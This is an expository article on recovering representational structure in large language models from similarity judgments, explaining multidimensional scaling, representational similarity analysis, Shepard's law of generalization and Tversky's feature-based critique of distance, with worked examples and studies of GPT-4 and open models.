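# Similarity judgments as a way to recover how large language models represent things

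## What similarity judgments are and why they are put to language models

A similarity judgment is an assessment of how alike two things are. It can be a number on a scale or a choice of which item in a small set is most like another. Psychologists have collected these judgments since the middle of the twentieth century because people cannot report how their minds organise colours or musical notes, but can easily say that orange is closer to red than to blue. Researchers can draw a map of the whole domain from enough of these answers. Since about 2023, they have also asked the same questions of large language models, programs such as those behind ChatGPT that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

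Colour is the simplest example. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar). In the main experiment, the model saw the colours only as hex codes, the labels used on web pages, such as #FF0000 for pure red. Each prompt began with three pairs and their human ratings, such as 0.76 for two shades of orange and 0.02 for a red and a sky blue (all three are in the 2023 preprint), followed by a new pair to rate. The team collected ten ratings for each pair and averaged them. Across fourteen colours, the averages correlated with human ratings from 1954 at r = .84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The team then extended the set to 23 colours and applied multidimensional scaling, which places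 items as points so that similar items lie close together. The points formed a ring, the familiar colour wheel.

The question does not mention a ring. Wavelengths of light run along a line from violet to red, and the line closes into a circle only because people find the two ends more alike than their wavelengths would suggest. The ring alone does not show how GPT-4 arrived at this similarity. It might have learned it from text about colour, calculated it from the amounts of red, green and blue in a hex code (though ratings of colour names still correlated at .79), or memorised something close to the published human table.

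### From answers to a structure

The route from ratings to a colour wheel has four steps, and each rests on an assumption that can fail.

A researcher first chooses the items, assuming that they belong together and that a label such as a hex code or the word "oboe" identifies roughly the same thing for the model as the light or the sound does for a person. The choice also limits what the map can show. If the chosen colours leave a large gap in the colour wheel, the map looks like a horseshoe. Marjieh and colleagues added extra colours to cover the wheel better.

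The researcher then asks about every pair. For n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 91 for fourteen colours and about 12.5 million for the 5,000 nouns in *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026). To avoid asking about each pair separately, that study had the model pick the two most related words out of sixteen, so that 313 choices per noun covered all the others. Whatever the format, the researcher assumes that "similar" keeps the same meaning from question to question. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) call similarity "ambiguous by design", because the experimenter leaves open in what respect the items should be compared in order to learn which respect the respondent chooses. But a respondent may then compare red and orange by hue and navy and black by brightness, so that the table combines judgments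 made on different criteria.

Researchers then put the answers into a similarity matrix, a square table whose cell for items i and j holds their judged similarity. Researchers who average ten answers into one cell assume that the answers vary around a single value. They usually also assume that the order of the two items makes no difference, so they need only half the table. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human judgments break this rule and others that any distance must obey.

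The last step is to find a structure that would explain the table. Multidimensional scaling assumes that similarity behaves like closeness in a space, usually one with few dimensions. It will produce a map from any table, even one of pure noise, so someone has to check how well the map fits. Even if it fits well, a tree or a list of shared features may explain the same numbers. Ku and colleagues claim only that the procedure puts strong constraints on the underlying representation. That seems right, because a system that stores colours as coordinates and one that stores them as a long list of sentences could, in principle, produce the same table.

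### What the model computes when it answers

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process. The prompt is the text the researcher supplies at the start. A rating of 0.76 is therefore a short string of tokens that continues the prompt, not a direct measurement of something inside the model.

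Ku and colleagues describe an experiment by McCoy and co-workers (2024) in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. Similarly, a model may give some ratings on a scale more often than others for reasons unrelated to the items.

Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of token. At zero the software always picks the most probable token, while at higher settings it sometimes picks a less probable one. Marjieh and colleagues used 0.7 for their similarity ratings, so ten requests about the same pair could return different numbers, and it made sense to average them.

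A large language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state, which depends on the token and the text before it. Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights Meta has published, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states consists of 4,096 numbers. No one can interpret such a list by eye, but researchers can measure how close two lists are to each other or train a linear probe. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to predict a property of the word, such as whether it is a noun. If the probe predicts well for words it was not trained on, the hidden states contain that information in a form that simple arithmetic can extract.

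### Three possible targets

A ring in GPT-4's similarity ratings of colours could be evidence about the ratings themselves, the hidden states behind them, or the human text the model learned from. Researchers easily shift from one of these subjects to another, but claims about each need different evidence.

The modest claim is only that a model's ratings have a certain structure when it is given a certain prompt. This claim requires no inference about what happens inside the model, and it is enough for some purposes, such as predicting how people would rate new items.

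A claim about a model's hidden states goes further than one about its answers, because the two can differ. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) shows this for spoken emphasis rather than similarity. The study used English audiobooks in which an algorithm had labelled every word with one of three degrees of emphasis. A linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3.8 27B, an open model, recovered the label from the text for 66.7% of words. When asked directly, the same model got 58.6% right, or 62.0% with 500 worked examples in the prompt. Giving each word its most common label also gets 62.0%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the probe learned from far more labelled sentences than the prompt contained, but recalibrating the answers and rewording the question did not close the gap. So a structure missing from a model's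 ratings may still exist in its hidden states. Ratings can also show a structure that the hidden states lack, for example if a model works out colour ratings from hex codes without having a stored colour circle.

Marjieh and colleagues collect similarity judgments from language models to study what human writing contains about perception. They imagine an expedition that finds a planet whose inhabitants have left nothing but a huge archive of writing, and ask how much of the inhabitants' perception one could reconstruct from it. A language model takes the place of the expedition, and human writing is the archive. People learn from seeing, hearing and handling things as well as from text, so whatever a text-trained model recovers is a lower bound on what language contains about perception. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on images, which complicates this argument. Marjieh and colleagues answer that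 its lead over the other models they tested was about as large for musical pitch (.16) as for colour (.15), where images should have helped most.

### What "representation" means here

Machine-learning researchers use the word "representation" for almost anything a network computes between input and output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, finds this usage too loose to explain anything and proposes four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; doing so enables behaviour that still works when circumstances change slightly; and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A street map of Toronto meets all four conditions when someone navigates by it. The same map carries information about the printer's ink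 supply, but it does not represent the ink, because no one uses the map to guide their behaviour towards ink.

Information has an exact definition here. For two variables X and Y it is

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the average surprise in observing X and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains once Y is known. If Y is no help in guessing X, the difference is zero. Probes address this condition, which is why *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects them with the old philosophical idea that smoke carries information about fire. They do not show that the model uses what the probe finds. Similarity ratings come at the matter from the other end. They are behaviour, and a stable pattern in them suggests that something inside supports it, without showing what.

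The obvious rival explanation is that the model has stored questions with their answers and looks them up. Yetman reports a test of this by Patel and Pavlick (2022). They gave a GPT model sixty examples of colour codes with their names, from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. Then they rotated the whole scheme, so that every code went with a wrong name but the relations among the colours stayed the same. Stored pairs should not have helped here, yet the model scored 36%. When they scrambled the pairs at random, which also destroys the relations, it scored 13%. Yetman does not regard such generalisation as proof of representation, but these results make pure look-up hard to believe in this case.

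Similarity judgments can recover only part of what Yetman's definition covers. A useful term for this part is representational structure, the pattern of which items are near, far or grouped in the way a person or model encodes them. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe the same idea for brains. They treat each neuron as one dimension of a space, so that the activity an object evokes is a point, and they focus on how the points lie relative to each other. The point for red can lie near the point for orange without anything in the brain being red.

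### Comparing two matrices

This view of representation comes with a way to compare very different systems. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini set it out for neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), and most people now call it RSA. Suppose that people and a model have both rated four colours (the numbers are invented).

| People | red | orange | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
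| red | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| orange | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| green | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| blue | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

| Model | red | orange | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| orange | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| blue | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The six cells above the diagonal in one table correlate with the same six cells in the other at r = .98. The model's ratings are higher in all six, but a correlation ignores the overall level and depends only on which pairs score high relative to the rest. The diagonal is excluded because everything is fully similar to itself, so including those cells would inflate the agreement. If the labels "orange" and "blue" are swapped in the model's table while the numbers stay in place, the correlation falls to −.36. Researchers test significance in the same way, by shuffling the labels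 many times and counting how often a shuffled table matches as well as the real one.

Researchers can also build these tables from brain scans or hidden states instead of ratings. They compute a dissimilarity for each pair of activity patterns, often 1 minus their correlation, and the rest of the analysis is the same. Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend comparing two tables by rank correlation when there is no reason to expect a linear relation between their values. Comparing tables avoids having to decide which neuron corresponds to which unit of a network. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per hidden state, Falcon3-10B has 3,072, and a person filling in a rating scale produces no such vector, yet all three yield a table over the same items. Schiekiera and colleagues use such tables to compare a model's answers with its own hidden states, layer by layer.

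RSA can also be a harder test than matching ratings one by one, because a model can get most single ratings about right and still get the relations among the items wrong. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people on several kinds of sentence. Models agreed with people fairly strongly when their judgments were compared directly, with GPT-4 the closest, but substantially less under RSA.

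### Why researchers use it on models

Ku and colleagues place the method within a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 for studying any system that processes information. Marr's computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers how these are physically realised. For bird flight, the three levels would be aerodynamics, patterns of flapping, and muscles and feathers. For a language model, they are the training objective (predict the next token), the representations it has learned, and the weights and activations that realise them. Similarity judgments belong to the algorithmic level, as does the study of systematic errors. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line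 between algorithm and implementation, and comparing ratings with hidden states does involve both levels.

Much of the appeal of similarity judgments is practical, because they require only a model's answers. Companies keep the weights and training data of many leading models private, so outsiders have only the answers to study, roughly as psychologists did before brain imaging. Researchers can also give people and models the same test, and decades of human ratings already exist for colours, tones, concepts and whole numbers. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey of cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, argues that the three fields keep duplicating each other's work because they lack a common language, which a shared table of items partly provides.

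When people rate similarity, researchers usually can't check the resulting map against the mental representations behind it. An open model lets them examine its internal representations and find out how much the ratings would have revealed to someone without that access. Schiekiera and colleagues built their study on this possibility.

Ku and colleagues discuss two reasons for caution in interpreting a closed model's answers. First, the wording of a prompt can lower a model's performance, what it does on a given occasion, without changing its competence, what it is able to do. Psychologists have long made this distinction. Second, companies train their models to give acceptable answers. When asked directly whether women are poor at management, GPT-4 cautioned against stereotypes. But when asked to assign words to "Julia" or "Ben", it often gave "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "office" and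 "salary" to Ben. As far as anyone knows, companies don't train models to adjust their judgments of colors such as orange and red, but this kind of training could affect ratings of social groups or political ideas.

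## How human similarity ratings became maps of perception

Researchers developed multidimensional scaling, the procedure that turned GPT-4's colour ratings into a ring, in the 1950s and 1960s to analyse human judgments. The classical version works out the positions of items from the distances between them, like redrawing a map from the distances between its towns. Torgerson (1951), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Multidimensional Scaling*, divided the work into three steps. The researcher finds how far apart the items are relative to each other, estimates a constant that turns these comparative distances into absolute ones, and then works out how many dimensions the distances need.

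### Four colours, worked through

Suppose people rate the similarity of red, yellow, green and blue, which lie in that order around a circle. They rate each pair of neighbours 0.50 and each pair of opposites 0.29 (invented numbers). Subtracting each rating from 1 gives a distance of 0.50 between neighbours and 0.71 between opposites.

The next move is to square the distances, which gives 0.25 for neighbours and about 0.50 for opposites. Squares are easier to work with because of a fact from school geometry. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the positions of two items, measured from the centre of the map, then

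d²ᵢⱼ = |xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|² − 2 xᵢ·xⱼ

The first two terms measure how far each item lies from the centre. The last contains the inner product of the two positions, which is positive when the items lie in roughly the same direction from the centre, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they are on opposite sides. The inner products are enough to draw the map, so the task is to remove the first two terms.

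Double-centring does this by subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each squared distance, adding back the mean of the whole table, and multiplying by −½. Here every row contains one zero, two 0.25s and one 0.50, so all the means are 0.25, and the calculation reduces to subtracting 0.25 from each squared distance and multiplying by −½.

| | red | yellow | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
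| red | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |
| yellow | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |
| green | −0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each item, that keeps its proportions when the table multiplies it, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. Multiplying the list (1, 0, −1, 0) by the table gives (0.25, 0, −0.25, 0), so its eigenvalue is 0.25. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue, and the other two eigenvalues are zero. Two equally important dimensions therefore capture everything in the ratings. Scaling each of these two eigenvectors to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue puts red at (0.35, 0), yellow at (0, 0.35), green at (−0.35, 0) and blue at (0, −0.35). These points form a square with sides of 0.50 and diagonals of 0.71,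 which match the original distances.

Real ratings rarely fit a map this exactly. Suppose people had given opposites a similarity of 0, so that their distance was 1.00. The distance from red to green through yellow is then 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, the same as the direct distance, so yellow must lie halfway along the straight line between them, and so must blue. But that would put yellow and blue in the same place, and the ratings put them 1.00 apart. No space, however many dimensions it has, can hold four points at these straight-line distances. The calculation shows this by producing a negative eigenvalue (the four are 0.50, 0.50, 0 and −0.25), which has no real square root to use as a coordinate. A researcher who ignores it and keeps the two positive ones still gets a square that looks just like the first, but its sides are 0.71 where the ratings called for 0.50.

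Torgerson's constant can fix this case. Adding 0.71 to every distance gives 1.21 for neighbours and 1.71 for opposites, which fit a square perfectly. A good fit can therefore depend on where one puts the zero of the rating scale, which the raters may never have thought about.

### Using only the order of the ratings

Classical scaling requires the step from 0.2 to 0.3 on a similarity scale to be as large as the step from 0.8 to 0.9, but nobody knows whether it is. In two 1962 papers, Roger Shepard, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, avoided this problem by using only the rank order of the ratings. If people rate red as more similar to orange than to blue, then red should lie closer to orange on the map, by whatever distance best fits the rest of the data. The non-metric version of scaling began with these papers, as Meulman recounts in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*.

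Shepard's colleague Joseph Kruskal made this idea precise two years later. In *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, he complained that most earlier approaches were vague about how distances on the map should correspond to the data. He proposed a measure of how poorly a map fits the data, called stress, and used a computer to search for the map with the lowest stress.

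The program begins with some arrangement of the points and measures the distances dᵢⱼ between them. It then looks for a set of target distances, written d̂ᵢⱼ, that follow the order of the ratings while staying as close as possible to the current distances. Suppose three pairs, from most to least similar, lie 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 apart on the current map. The last two are in the wrong order, and the nearest numbers that are not are 0.3, 0.55 and 0.55. In a form that many programs report, according to Groenen and van de Velden (2004), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, stress is

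Stress = √[ Σ(d̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σd²ᵢⱼ ]

where both sums run over all pairs. For the three pairs this gives √(0.005/0.70), or about 0.085. Dividing by the squared distances stops the program from lowering stress just by shrinking the map. The program moves the points a little to reduce stress, computes new targets, and carries on until nothing improves.

A non-metric scaling program can get stuck in an arrangement that no small move improves, even though a better one exists. A common precaution is to start from a metric solution and run the program several times. In *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022) did both and kept the best of four non-metric runs.

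Non-metric scaling can fit the awkward colours above by placing them at the corners of a square. Every diagonal is longer than every side, which is all that the order of the ratings requires, so the stress is zero. But when there are few items, order alone constrains their positions very little. For example, three points on a line at 0, 1 and 3 have their distances in the same order as points at 0, 1 and 100. Spence's *Monte Carlo Simulation Studies* reviews experiments in which researchers generated points in a known arrangement, added random error to the distances and checked whether the programs could recover the original. The programs did best with many points, few dimensions and little error. Spence recommends at least six items for each expected dimension, so about twelve for a two-dimensional map. With fewer, the stress can seem acceptably low even when the map looks almost nothing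 like the correct one.

The user has to tell the program how many dimensions to use. More dimensions allow lower stress, so the user can't just pick the number with the lowest stress. Groenen and van de Velden know of no definite rule. One common approach is to plot stress against the number of dimensions and stop at the bend, where adding another dimension starts to reduce stress only slightly. Another is to stop once stress falls below 0.2, a threshold that goes back to Kruskal. They think the most important criterion may be whether anyone can interpret the result, which is why the great majority of published maps have two dimensions. Interpretability is a reasonable criterion for exploring data, but a researcher who already expects a colour wheel will find two dimensions easy to interpret.

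### Colours and musical notes

Ekman's colour study of 1954 supplied the table on which generations of scaling programs have cut their teeth, and against which researchers later compared GPT-4. Thirty-one people judged every pair of fourteen colours, from a bluish purple at 434 nanometres to a red at 674, on a scale from "no similarity" to "identical". Groenen and van de Velden print the averages as dissimilarities, where 0 means identical and 1 completely different. This is how far some of the other colours lay from the purple:

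| Wavelength (nm) | 445 | 490 | 555 | 584 | 610 | 674 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity from 434 nm | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Dissimilarity from purple rises until the yellow at 584 nanometres and then falls. The red at the far end of the spectrum looks more similar to purple than green does, so a ring can represent these dissimilarities but a line can't.

Ekman's own factor analysis of the table gave five factors, roughly violet, blue, green, yellow and red. In 1962 Shepard used his new program to reanalyse the same answers from the same thirty-one people, and he needed only two dimensions, in which the fourteen colours fell close to a circle. The five factors describe five kinds of colour, while the circle also shows how each kind shades into the next and where the series closes. Only the relative positions of the points carry information, because rotating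 or flipping the circle doesn't change any distance. "Left" and "up" therefore mean nothing until someone finds a property that varies in that direction.

Groenen and van de Velden also show how the non-metric version improves the fit to these data. They plot each pair's distance on the map against its dissimilarity, in a Shepard diagram. When they forced distances to be proportional to dissimilarities, the map put similar colours too close together and very different ones too far apart. This pattern went away when they kept only the order of the dissimilarities. People seem to reach the end of the rating scale early, so once two colours are plainly different, making them more different hardly changes the rating. Most of the larger dissimilarities in Ekman's table fall between 0.9 and 1.

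A map of musical pitch needs a third dimension. Frequency rises steadily along a piano keyboard, but a C sounds in some respects more like the C an octave above it than like the F sharp halfway between. Shepard therefore represented pitch as a helix, in which height stands for how high a note is and position around the axis stands for its name. Each full turn leads to the same note one octave up, directly above the first. The shape of the helix determines how close notes an octave apart are relative to other pairs. If the radius is 1 and each turn rises by h, notes an octave apart are separated by a distance of h, and notes half an octave apart by √(4 + h²/4). Notes an octave apart are therefore closer when h is less than about 2.3. For a listener who heard no special similarity between notes an octave apart, the helix would be stretched almost into a straight line.

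### From confusions to similarities

Researchers can also make such a map without ratings, from mistakes in identifying items. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2003) describes experiments in which a person or an animal learns a different response to each item and then encounters the items one at a time. If people often mistake one Morse signal for another, the two are presumably close together in their minds.

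Let pᵢⱼ be the proportion of trials on which people give the response for j when the item is i. Shepard converted these proportions into similarities with the formula

sᵢⱼ = √[ pᵢⱼ pⱼᵢ / (pᵢᵢ pⱼⱼ) ]

Suppose people name tone A correctly 80% of the time and call it B the other 20%, and name tone B correctly 90% of the time and call it A the other 10%. The similarity between the two tones is then √(0.20 × 0.10 / (0.80 × 0.90)), or about 0.17.

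The division is meant to remove the effect of favourite answers. Someone who says "A" whenever in doubt will often mistake B for A, regardless of how alike they sound. Suppose the chance of answering j to item i is proportional to bⱼsᵢⱼ, where bⱼ is the person's general readiness to answer j and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two items. Dividing bⱼsᵢⱼ by the sum of the same product over all possible answers gives a probability. When these probabilities are put into Shepard's formula, each b and each sum appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. This leaves the square root of s²ᵢⱼ, which is the similarity itself. Psychologists call this account of mistakes the similarity-choice model. If it is wrong, the formula may not remove the bias cleanly. The formula also gives only one number for each pair, regardless of which item was more often mistaken for the other,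 so it discards the asymmetries that Tversky later used to argue against treating similarity as distance.

### Shepard's law

With maps from many such experiments in hand, Shepard could ask how similarity depends on distance. In 1987 he proposed an answer that he thought would hold for any intelligent creature anywhere. The chance that a response learned for one item carries over to another falls off exponentially with the distance between them in psychological space:

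g(d) = e^(−d)

with distance in suitable units. At a distance of 1 the chance is 37% of what it is at zero, at 2 it is 14%, and at 3 it is 5%. Shepard found curves of this shape for geometric forms, speech sounds, Morse signals and colours, the last in pigeons as well as people.

He also had an argument for why the curve should have this shape. Suppose a bird has eaten a poisonous butterfly. Butterflies differ in wing shade, and the poisonous ones occupy an unbroken stretch of shades that includes the one the bird ate. The bird doesn't know where the stretch begins or how long it is. If its length is s, the chance that it also includes a butterfly whose shade is a distance d from the first is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. For any given s, this chance falls in a straight line to zero as d increases. But the bird has to average over all the lengths the stretch might have, and averaging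 steep and shallow lines produces a curve that drops quickly at first and then levels off. If the probability density of length s is s·e^(−s), the average is exactly e^(−d). Other assumptions about length give somewhat different curves, but they all bend the same way.

Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, disputes the existing explanations and derives the same curve from limited capacity. He argues that it appears in any system that minimizes the harm from its perceptual errors, given a limited ability to process information. The two arguments could both be right, and neither implies that the exponential curve is specific to human brains.

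Testing the law is difficult because, as Chater and Vitányi point out, psychological distance can only be measured indirectly. Researchers take the distances from a map built from the same judgments whose fall-off they want to plot. Non-metric scaling helps because it assumes only that similarity falls as distance grows, so it doesn't presuppose an exponential curve.

Most of the older evidence concerned ten or twenty simple, artificial items. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) used photographs, 120 each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They had 214,200 existing similarity ratings of pairs of pictures, and they collected 390,819 new judgments from 2,406 people in the United States. These participants judged how likely the animal, fruit or vegetable in one picture was to have a certain enzyme if the one in the other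 picture had it. The enzyme was fictitious so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about biology. The team converted the answers into similarities with Shepard's formula and made non-metric maps in four dimensions, the smallest number that brought stress below 0.2 in every set.

They then compared an exponential curve with a straight line, a quadratic curve and a very flexible curve that could take almost any smooth shape. For the similarity ratings, the exponential accounted for 85% of the variation among animal pairs, 58% among fruits and 65% among vegetables. The straight line accounted for 78%, 44% and 51%. The flexible curve improved on the exponential by less than one percentage point in each set, which is good evidence that the exponential missed no systematic pattern. The quadratic did almost as well, though, so the ratings are stronger evidence for a steep drop that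 levels off than for an exponential in particular.

The enzyme judgments are weaker evidence. The exponential beat the straight line by only about two percentage points in each set, and for vegetables it accounted for just 20% of the variation. Much of that poor fit is due to noise. When the team split the raters of each vegetable pair into two random halves, the averages of the halves correlated at only .19, so no curve could predict the ratings well. The similarity and enzyme judgments also differed rather a lot, correlating at .71 for animals, .55 for fruits and .36 for vegetables.

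### When the map misleads

A flat map can look orderly even when the data contain no order. If people find four items all equally different from each other, an exact map needs four points at equal distances. Those points form a pyramid with triangular faces, which doesn't fit on a flat page. The best compromise in two dimensions is a square. If the target distances are kept equal, as the ratings were, the square's stress is about 0.17, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for an acceptable fit. A square or small ring made from a handful of items is therefore weak evidence that anything circular underlies the answers. Ekman's fourteen colours are only slightly above Spence's minimum of twelve.

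For larger sets of items, Spence suggests comparing the stress with that of random rankings of the same number of items in the same number of dimensions. If the two are close, the map is probably not worth much. If the real data's stress is a third or half as large, the map deserves much more confidence. He warns against making too much of a result that is merely better than chance. Data are rarely pure noise, so such a result shows little, much like finding that a correlation is not exactly zero.

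Using too few dimensions can also mislead, by placing dissimilar items together. If one keeps only the first eigenvector of the original four colours, red and green go to opposite ends of a line while yellow and blue land on the same spot in the middle, although people rated their similarity at just 0.29. Likewise, a pitch helix seen from above puts every C in the same place. The picture doesn't show that these items are really far apart, which is another reason to check the stress or the eigenvalues as well. Some structures are also not spatial. Shepard (1980), in *Multidimensional Scaling, Tree-Fitting, and Clustering*, argued that maps and trees bring out complementary aspects of the same data. The photographs support this to some extent. Fruits and vegetables spread out continuously, largely by colour, but the animals fell into groups such as birds, reptiles and carnivores, which a tree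 might describe just as well.

Averaging over people can produce a structure that none of them has. Suppose people rate the similarity of light red, dark red, dark green and light green paints. Half of them attend only to hue, and rate a pair 1 if the hues match and 0 if they don't. The other half do the same with lightness. In the averaged table, two paints that share either hue or lightness have a similarity of 0.50, and two that share neither have 0. These are the awkward ratings from before, and non-metric scaling places the paints at the corners of a perfect square, with hue along one side and lightness along the other, even though each rater used only one dimension and saw two groups of two.

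Ashby, Maddox and Lee (1994), in *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling*, found that this problem is general. A standard scaling model will probably fit the averages well whatever the structure of the individual answers, and it often fits them excellently even when it fails for every person. The similarity-choice model behind the confusion formula has the same weakness. They suspect this happens because averaging makes the data more symmetrical. One person's answers may depend on which item comes first, but the averages depend on it less, and a table of distances has to be symmetrical. The problem can also occur with a single respondent. Researchers who average ten answers from a language model would get the same false square if the model compared the paints by hue in some answers and by lightness in others.

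The obvious precaution is to look at each person's table before averaging. Some programs, such as INDSCAL, analyze all the tables together and let each person weight a shared set of dimensions differently, which would reveal the two groups of paint raters. In *Avoiding the dangers of averaging across subjects when using multidimensional scaling*, Lee and Pope (2003) propose a Bayesian measure for choosing between maps, which weighs how well a map fits against how many dimensions it uses. They were responding in particular to a simulation by Ashby and colleagues, which generated noisy answers using one definition of distance and found that a different definition sometimes fitted the averaged answers better.

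## Tversky's case against distance, and the tests it supplies

A map made by multidimensional scaling can show only relations that distances can have. Any distance δ obeys three rules, the metric axioms:

- Minimality: δ(a,b) ≥ δ(a,a) = 0. Every item is at distance zero from itself, and nothing is closer to it than that. (Mathematicians also require a positive distance between different items.)
- Symmetry: δ(a,b) = δ(b,a).
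- The triangle inequality: δ(a,b) + δ(b,c) ≥ δ(a,c). A detour through b is never shorter than the direct route.

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, asked whether judged dissimilarity follows these rules. He thought minimality doubtful, symmetry false and the triangle inequality unconvincing.

Tversky doubted minimality because of experiments in which people say whether two items are the same. They recognise some identical pairs more reliably than others, so items seem to differ in how similar they are to themselves. People sometimes mistake an item for a particular other item more often than they identify it correctly. Shepard's formula for turning confusions into similarities removes these differences by giving every item a similarity of 1 to itself.

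Tversky argued against symmetry by pointing to ordinary speech. People say that a son resembles his father and that an ellipse is like a circle, but seldom the reverse. The better-known or more typical thing usually comes second. He expected similarity judgments to follow the same pattern, with an ellipse judged more similar to a circle than a circle to an ellipse.

Tversky adapted an example from William James to cast doubt on the triangle inequality, though not to refute it. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because the two are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

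### Similarity as a count of features

Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features instead of positions in a space. If A is the set of features of item a, and B the set of features of item b, then the similarity of a to b is

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

A∩B contains the features that both items have, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. The function f measures how much the features in a set stand out, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. Tversky called this the contrast model. Different weights give different measures of similarity. If α and β are zero, only shared features count. If θ is zero and α equals β, only the unshared features count, and dissimilarity behaves like a distance.

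Suppose a student knows eight things about North Korea and fourteen about China, and six of them are true of both countries (the numbers are invented). Let each feature count as 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. Then:

- North Korea to China: 6 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 3.4
- China to North Korea: 6 − 0.5 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6

In general, subtracting one direction from the other gives

S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β)[f(B−A) − f(A−B)]

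This is positive when α is greater than β and b's own features are more striking than a's. Tversky expects α to be greater because someone who hears "how similar is a to b?" concentrates on a, so a's own features count more heavily against the similarity. A toy train is quite similar to a real train, which has most of the toy's features, but a real train is less similar to a toy train because it has many features the toy lacks. If the question is how similar two things are *to each other*, neither is the focus, so α should equal β and the asymmetry should disappear.

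The model is of little use unless people can say what the features are. Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of all 66 pairs of twelve vehicles, from bus to sled, and had 40 others list each vehicle's features. Together, the numbers of shared and distinctive features correlated with the ratings at .72. The correlation rose to .87 when he gave more weight to features that more people mentioned, and less to shared features that many of the vehicles had.

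### Rating the same pair in both directions

Tversky and Itamar Gati tested whether similarity is symmetric using 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent, such as the USA and Mexico. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 20, with the order of the countries reversed for one group.

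In *Studies of Similarity*, a 1978 chapter, Tversky and Gati report that similarity ratings for pairs of countries were higher on average when the more prominent country came second. North Korea's similarity to China averaged about 14.2, while China's to North Korea averaged 13.1. Mexico's similarity to the USA averaged about 7.6, and the USA's to Mexico 6.5. Over all pairs, the difference was 0.42 points (p < .01), only about 2% of the scale. Some pairs went the other way. West Germany's similarity to Austria averaged 15.6, and Austria's to West Germany about 15.2.

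People's mistakes showed the same asymmetry. Psychologists usually explained asymmetric confusions by people's preference for certain answers. To rule this out, Tversky and Yoav Cohen showed 32 people two letters very briefly and asked only whether they were the same. People knew in advance which letter would be the standard. In pairs where one letter contained the other, as E contains F, they mistook the simpler letter for a more complex standard on 17.1% of trials, and the more complex letter for a simpler standard on 12.4%.

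The asymmetry in ratings has proved harder to reproduce. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) had 84 American students rate the similarity of pairs of countries and animals from 1 to 9, with different students rating each direction. When the list contained only countries and animals, the country pairs averaged 5.48 in one direction and 5.39 in the other, and the animal pairs averaged 4.88 in both. Asking about similarity "with respect to size" made no difference. However, these groups had only about 21 students each, and an asymmetry the size of Tversky and Gati's would be only 0.18 points on this scale, so the experiment could have missed it.

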